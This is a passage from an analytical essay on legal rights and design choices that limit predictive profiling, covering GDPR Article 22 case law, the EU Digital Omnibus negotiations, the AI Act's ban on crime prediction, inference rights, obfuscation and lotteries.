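The exception reading of the claim to be treated as unpredictable suits a clinic best. A patient gains from an accurate forecast, and the last-word reading doesn't help her much, because nothing she says will change whether a drug works on her tumour. She needs her doctor to check whether the forecast fits her, and to check more carefully before withholding a treatment than before inviting her to a screening. The consent reading should apply only when the clinic wants to go beyond her medical data, for example by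 searching her social media for signs of depression. Asking her first would take the clinic little effort.

The exception reading doesn't protect a customer from her insurer. If she has the heart condition, a careful check will confirm that her risk is 30%, and she will owe £6,000. More accurate forecasts make her position worse, because they leave her no mistake to challenge. The open-options reading protects her better, because it requires that cover stay available at a price she can afford, whatever her profile shows.

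It can still be acceptable to predict her costs. If insurers must charge everyone £2,000, they lose £4,000 on average on each customer with the condition, so they have a reason to advertise only to people who look healthy. The Netherlands and Germany deal with this by moving money between insurers according to their customers' expected costs. In the example, a central fund would take £1,000 from insurers for each of the 80 customers at lower risk and pay them £4,000 for each of the other 20. An insurer would then have no financial reason to avoid a woman with a heart condition. The forecast that could have made cover unaffordable for her would be used to compensate her insurer.

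## Legal rights and design choices that limit profiling

Payments between health insurers and bans on personalised prices each apply to one kind of business, but some legal rights apply to almost any organisation that profiles people. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts important decisions made by software alone, with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal obligations.

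Article 22 supports the last-word reading of the claim to be treated as unpredictable better than it supports the other three. A company can try to avoid the article by adding an employee who has no real influence on the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that the article still applied when Uber closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, because the staff who checked the software's conclusions had made little more than a symbolic contribution.

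### Two rulings on credit scores

Later that year the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way round Article 22. A German borrower, known in the case as OQ, had been refused a loan after a poor report from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. On that view, OQ might have had no useful rights against either, because a lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree to a contract.

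The last-word reading puts the duty on whoever makes the offer, and this ruling also puts it on the agency. That helps an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts, because the agency can correct the file. It helps less if she wants to start with a smaller loan, since the agency can't lend her anything.

CK, the Austrian customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract, won a ruling from the Court in February 2025 that people in CK's position can demand a clear explanation of which personal data the agency used and how it reached its result. Sending them the formula isn't enough. The agency might instead tell them how the result would have changed if their data had been different. If it objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

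People can use an explanation of this kind to decide what to do next. Suppose an agency tells a woman that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. She can then pay one. If it tells her that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she learns that nothing she does now will help, which at least gives her grounds to object.

### Rewriting Article 22

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposal to simplify EU data laws, would reword Article 22, replacing the right "not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of the only cases in which companies may make them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

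"Never, except in these cases" and "only in these cases" logically allow the same decisions, but judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, worried that companies would read the new wording too broadly. They pointed out that in the SCHUFA case the Court had treated the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and they asked legislators to write "shall not" into the text.

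The Commission would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. On a strict view of the present law, a lender that could hire people to read its applications doesn't need software to decide them. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that the possibility of a human decision shouldn't rule out software. But they wanted this point only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, so that nobody would think any contract was enough to justify an automated decision.

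The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, took a similar course. Its April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a draft that kept the prohibition and explained the contract exception in a recital. The draft was unchanged on this point in June, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, after which the two can negotiate. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft by two parliamentary committees also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Article 22 will therefore probably keep its present structure, and the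 current text applies in the meantime.

The same negotiations affect the consent reading, on which nobody may make predictions about a person without her permission. The Commission wanted to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, and to make most websites obey. The Council dropped this idea. Under its text, a website would only have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A woman who regularly visits 50 websites might therefore have to refuse 150 times a year. Many people will give in before then, and their consent will reflect impatience more than a wish to be tracked.

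White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change. Many companies store profiles under a code number instead of a name, and a narrower definition might have left some of those profiles outside the GDPR. The Council's new article on such data could still have part of that effect.

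### A ban and an opt-out

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", and gave debts, number of children and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a forecast by themselves.

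This is close to Véliz's argument from respect, and stricter than the last-word reading, because accuracy is no defence and the person can't waive the protection. However, the ban is narrow. Police may still use AI to help assess a suspect whom objective facts, such as fingerprints at the scene, already link to a crime. Software that forecasts burglaries by street, without profiling anybody, generally falls outside the ban. A model like Rotterdam's for ranking benefit claimants would probably fall outside it too, if it was used to find administrative rather than criminal breaches.

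Under regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025, companies that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care must tell people beforehand and generally let them opt out. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Choosing which adverts to show someone doesn't count as a significant decision. The rules also exempt data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so they won't apply to many bank loans.

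A company can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the software's output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In effect, the company can choose between versions of the consent reading and the last-word reading. Most companies will presumably prefer to offer an appeal, because only people unhappy with the result will use it.

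### Justifying an inference

These rights mostly apply to decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European law gives people some control over the data that go into a system but very little over what organisations conclude from those data. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete them. In one ruling they discuss, the Court of Justice accepted that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but his right to correct them did not let him change his wrong answers after the exam. Someone who thinks an organisation has judged her badly must usually rely on other laws, such as employment law.

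Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade someone's privacy or damage her reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but that an organisation uses for important decisions. Before drawing one, the organisation would have to show that its data are acceptable and relevant and its methods reliable. Wachter's later work on artificial immutability demands the same kind of justification. People could challenge inferences they thought unreasonable. A lender that wanted to score applicants by how they charge their phones would have to justify this before scoring anyone, and might fail because the data were unacceptable even if the method was reliable.

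The proposal resembles the consent reading but is more workable. Whoever makes the inference still bears the duty, but must justify the inference instead of getting each person's permission, so nobody loses her protection by clicking "agree". The proposal also helps under the exception reading, because it would remove rules that are unreliable for everybody. It would do little for someone when an inference about her is relevant, reliable and true.

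The main drawback is that companies would have to reveal more about their methods. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that legislators would have to weigh the right against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Regulators would also need to publish examples of data that companies may not use for particular purposes, because most companies would approve their own data if they could decide for themselves what is acceptable.

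### Is a human decision better?

A right to human intervention is valuable only if humans add something to the decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines whether people should have such a right when American governments hand out benefits or use force against individuals. He considers four justifications: machines might make more mistakes overall; people might lose the chance to take part in the decision and to hear and give reasons; a machine might not reason properly or consider the individual; and automation might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

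On accuracy, he mentions Flint, Michigan, which had highly effective software for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. He also discusses a case that seems to support the right. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and the error came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into it.

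Huq thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it seems. People choose a model's data and the outcome it predicts, so the dispute is mostly about when they get involved. He instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. He would also keep machines away from decisions that need moral judgement, and from cases where what matters has no measurable proxy, such as a job where no figure shows how well someone performs.

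Statisticians call a model well calibrated if, for example, 30 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 30% risk of default go on to default. Calibration alone would be too weak a standard, because if 10% of all borrowers default, a model that gives everybody a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one borrower from another. Huq's version of the standard also includes fair procedure, privacy and equality.

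His doubts barely weaken the last-word reading, which doesn't depend on who or what makes the decision. A program that raises a borrower's limit after six payments on time gives her more of a say than a clerk who agrees with every score. His doubts are a stronger objection to requiring a human to make every decision in the first place. Taylor's case supports the more modest requirement that a person review automated refusals.

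### Other people's data

Benn and Lazar object to relying on individual consent because a company can learn about one person from other people's data. The same objection applies to any right that people exercise only over their own data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls the interest at stake predictive privacy. On his account, an organisation violates someone's predictive privacy if it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, and the prediction could lead to decisions that harm people.

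Suppose 20,000 volunteers consent to a company comparing their social media posts with their medical records. The company uses this data to train a model to detect depression, then runs the model on five million other users. If one volunteer withdraws her data and the company retrains the model, the new model will be almost identical.

Techniques that protect study participants don't solve this problem either. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more whether or not he took part, so no method of protecting participants could have prevented the increase.

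Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier therefore want to regulate trained models as well as personal data. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, organisations must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in incompatible ways. If the principle covered models, a hospital could build one to find patients who need help but couldn't sell it to an employer. This would achieve much of what the consent reading is meant to achieve, without asking millions of people for permission. However, some good uses would be delayed or lost because nobody had thought of them in advance. Regulators would also have to keep track of who holds which model, and a model is much easier to copy than the records used to train it.

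### Arguing with the model

People could also have a say in how an organisation builds its model. Hildebrandt wants the people a model will affect to help choose its data, the outcome it predicts and the measure of success. She also wants them to learn what the model can't do and to be able to demand a rival model. She calls this agonistic machine learning, after a strand of political theory, associated with Chantal Mouffe, that treats continuing conflict between opponents as healthy for a democracy.

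For example, borrowers might ask a bank to compare a model that uses six months of records with one that uses five years. If the two are equally accurate, the bank's staff should first check the applicants on whom the models disagree, which serves the exception reading. The comparison also suits the open-options reading, because it prevents one description of a person from becoming the only one.

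Taking part takes time, and those who volunteer may not be typical. One project, WeBuildAI, came close to testing the idea. Its researchers worked with an American charity that passes on donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would share out the donations, and software combined the models by a vote to recommend who should get each donation. The researchers reported that this made the distribution fairer and that participants thought better of the process. But everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, whereas a bank and the applicants it refuses share fewer aims.

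People can also study a profiler without its cooperation, which is called counter-profiling. They use software to try to find out how others profile them, often by varying one detail and observing what changes. Researchers used this method in the experiment on Google's job adverts, running 1,000 automated browsers with the gender set to male in half and female in the other half. One careers service's adverts promised salaries above $200,000, and Google showed them 1,852 times to the "men" and 318 times to the "women".

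Counter-profiling supports the last-word reading, since people can't dispute a profile whose effects they haven't noticed. But companies can block automated accounts, and software that monitors how companies profile a particular person may need as much information about that person as the companies do.

Delacroix and Veale doubt that such knowledge is enough. In their example, a house dims the lights when a father is about to lose his temper. Counter-profiling might reveal which change in his voice triggers the dimming, but the house would still calm him, and he wouldn't have to face his anger. They propose that designers reward people for using technology in unexpected ways.

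Something similar happened by accident at Twitter, where users began marking topics with hashtags in 2007 and the company later built them into the service. A company could encourage this by letting users adjust parts of its product and by treating unexpected uses as successes rather than prediction errors. This would serve the open-options reading well. But the company would have to accept users who are harder to predict, and it would need to distinguish inventive customers from criminals, since unusual behavior can be a sign of fraud, which is why banks look for unusual purchases to detect stolen cards. No large service seems to have tried this deliberately, so its benefits are still a guess.

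### Gaps and noise

The American legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that people develop by trying things out in places that nobody fully organises or observes. She therefore wants the law and technology to preserve gaps in what organisations collect and combine, an idea she calls semantic discontinuity. A pharmacy's records, for instance, would stay separate from a supermarket's, and neither would reach an employer, even if combining them were cheap and each company's terms allowed it. This approach serves the open-options reading, because an employer can't hold a bad year against someone if it never receives the records.

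A gap between sets of records protects people best when it applies to everybody. If no company may link pharmacy records to shopping records, none can train a model to guess one from the other. But gaps also hide useful facts, such as two specialists prescribing drugs that are unsafe together, so the case for them is weaker inside a health service than between a health service and the companies around it.

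Some evidence suggests that when privacy-conscious people opt out of tracking, everyone else becomes a little easier to profile. The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked visitors to travel websites before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The number of people the company could observe fell by about 12.5%, but it could follow the rest for longer. One likely reason is that people who cared about privacy used to delete their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, so one visitor looked like several. When they opted out instead, the remaining data became cleaner.

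Obfuscation takes the opposite approach by adding data. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote a guide to the technique, define it as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. Nissenbaum helped to create TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random searches in the background so that a search engine can't tell which ones the user typed. People who never consented to a profile can use obfuscation without anyone's permission, so it lets them act on the consent reading themselves.

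Adding random searches to a person's real ones can fail to hide her interests. Suppose a woman makes 20 searches a day, six of them about babies, and her software adds 80 more, spread evenly over 40 topics. Two of the added searches will be about babies, for a total of eight out of 100. If all 100 were random, only two or three would be about babies, so her interest still stands out.

In 2010, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena tested TrackMeNot on real searches and found that standard machine learning, trained on a user's earlier searches, could pick out about half of her real searches while hardly ever mistaking a fake one for a real one. Better software could invent more convincing searches, but companies could also get better at detecting them. Obfuscation can also harm the user, since a fake search for payday loans may give her a worse profile than the true one.

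### Letting chance decide

Organisations can let chance settle some decisions. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that an arbitrary rule shared by many employers doesn't shut someone out of a whole field.

The ten employers who use the same filter each shortlist 20 of the same 100 applicants. Each could instead shortlist the ten applicants the filter ranks highest and draw the other ten by lot from the 20 ranked next.

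| Place in the ranking | Shortlists without a lottery | Average shortlists with a lottery | Chance of at least one with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 21–30 | 0 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 31–100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With the lottery, each of the ten people ranked 21 to 30 is almost certain to reach at least one shortlist, when otherwise every employer would have rejected them. If half of those ranked 11 to 20 would do the job well, and 46% of those ranked 21 to 30, each employer expects 4.8 good candidates in the ten places filled by lottery instead of five. The loss is small because a filter rarely distinguishes well between the 18th applicant and the 25th. It would grow quickly if the employers extended the lottery to everyone.

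A lottery indirectly serves the exception reading by giving some of the people a rule misjudges a chance the rule would have denied them, without anyone having to identify them. It also lets employers test the filter, just as they could by interviewing a few rejected applicants at random. But it doesn't give applicants the last word, since nothing they do affects the draw.

Research funders have tried lotteries. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to choose among proposals for one type of grant that meet a minimum standard. When researchers surveyed applicants, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 40% accepted one for other types. People who had applied to a lottery were probably more willing than most to accept one, so loan applicants might be less willing. Lotteries are also better suited to allocating scarce places than to deciding what people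 deserve, such as a prison sentence.

### Predicting a surprise

For a service that wants to offer variety, the best way to surprise someone may be to profile her more closely. If a catalogue of 10,000 films includes 100 that a viewer would love but never choose for herself, showing her ten random films a week will turn up one of the 100 about every ten weeks. A model whose picks are right one time in five would show her two a week. But the service would have to estimate what she expects as well as what she likes, which takes a fuller profile than ordinary recommendations do.

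The company would also choose which surprises to show the viewer, and would probably favour those that keep her watching. It would have planned her discoveries, unlike those Peter Walsh makes on his walk through London.

The service can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing at random from a better list. Suppose 50 of the 100 films are among the 1,000 that critics rate most highly. Ten random films from that list would include one she would love about every two weeks, without any profile. Choosing films by popularity alone would work less well, since Alibaba's customers saw a narrower range of products when the company stopped using their data. An even random draw gives little-known films the same chance as famous ones.

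She could then have ordinary recommendations on most of the page and one row that ignores her profile. It would be better for the service to leave what she picks there out of her profile unless she asks to include it. Otherwise the random row becomes another source of data about her, and trying one documentary about beekeeping could bring her ten more the next evening.
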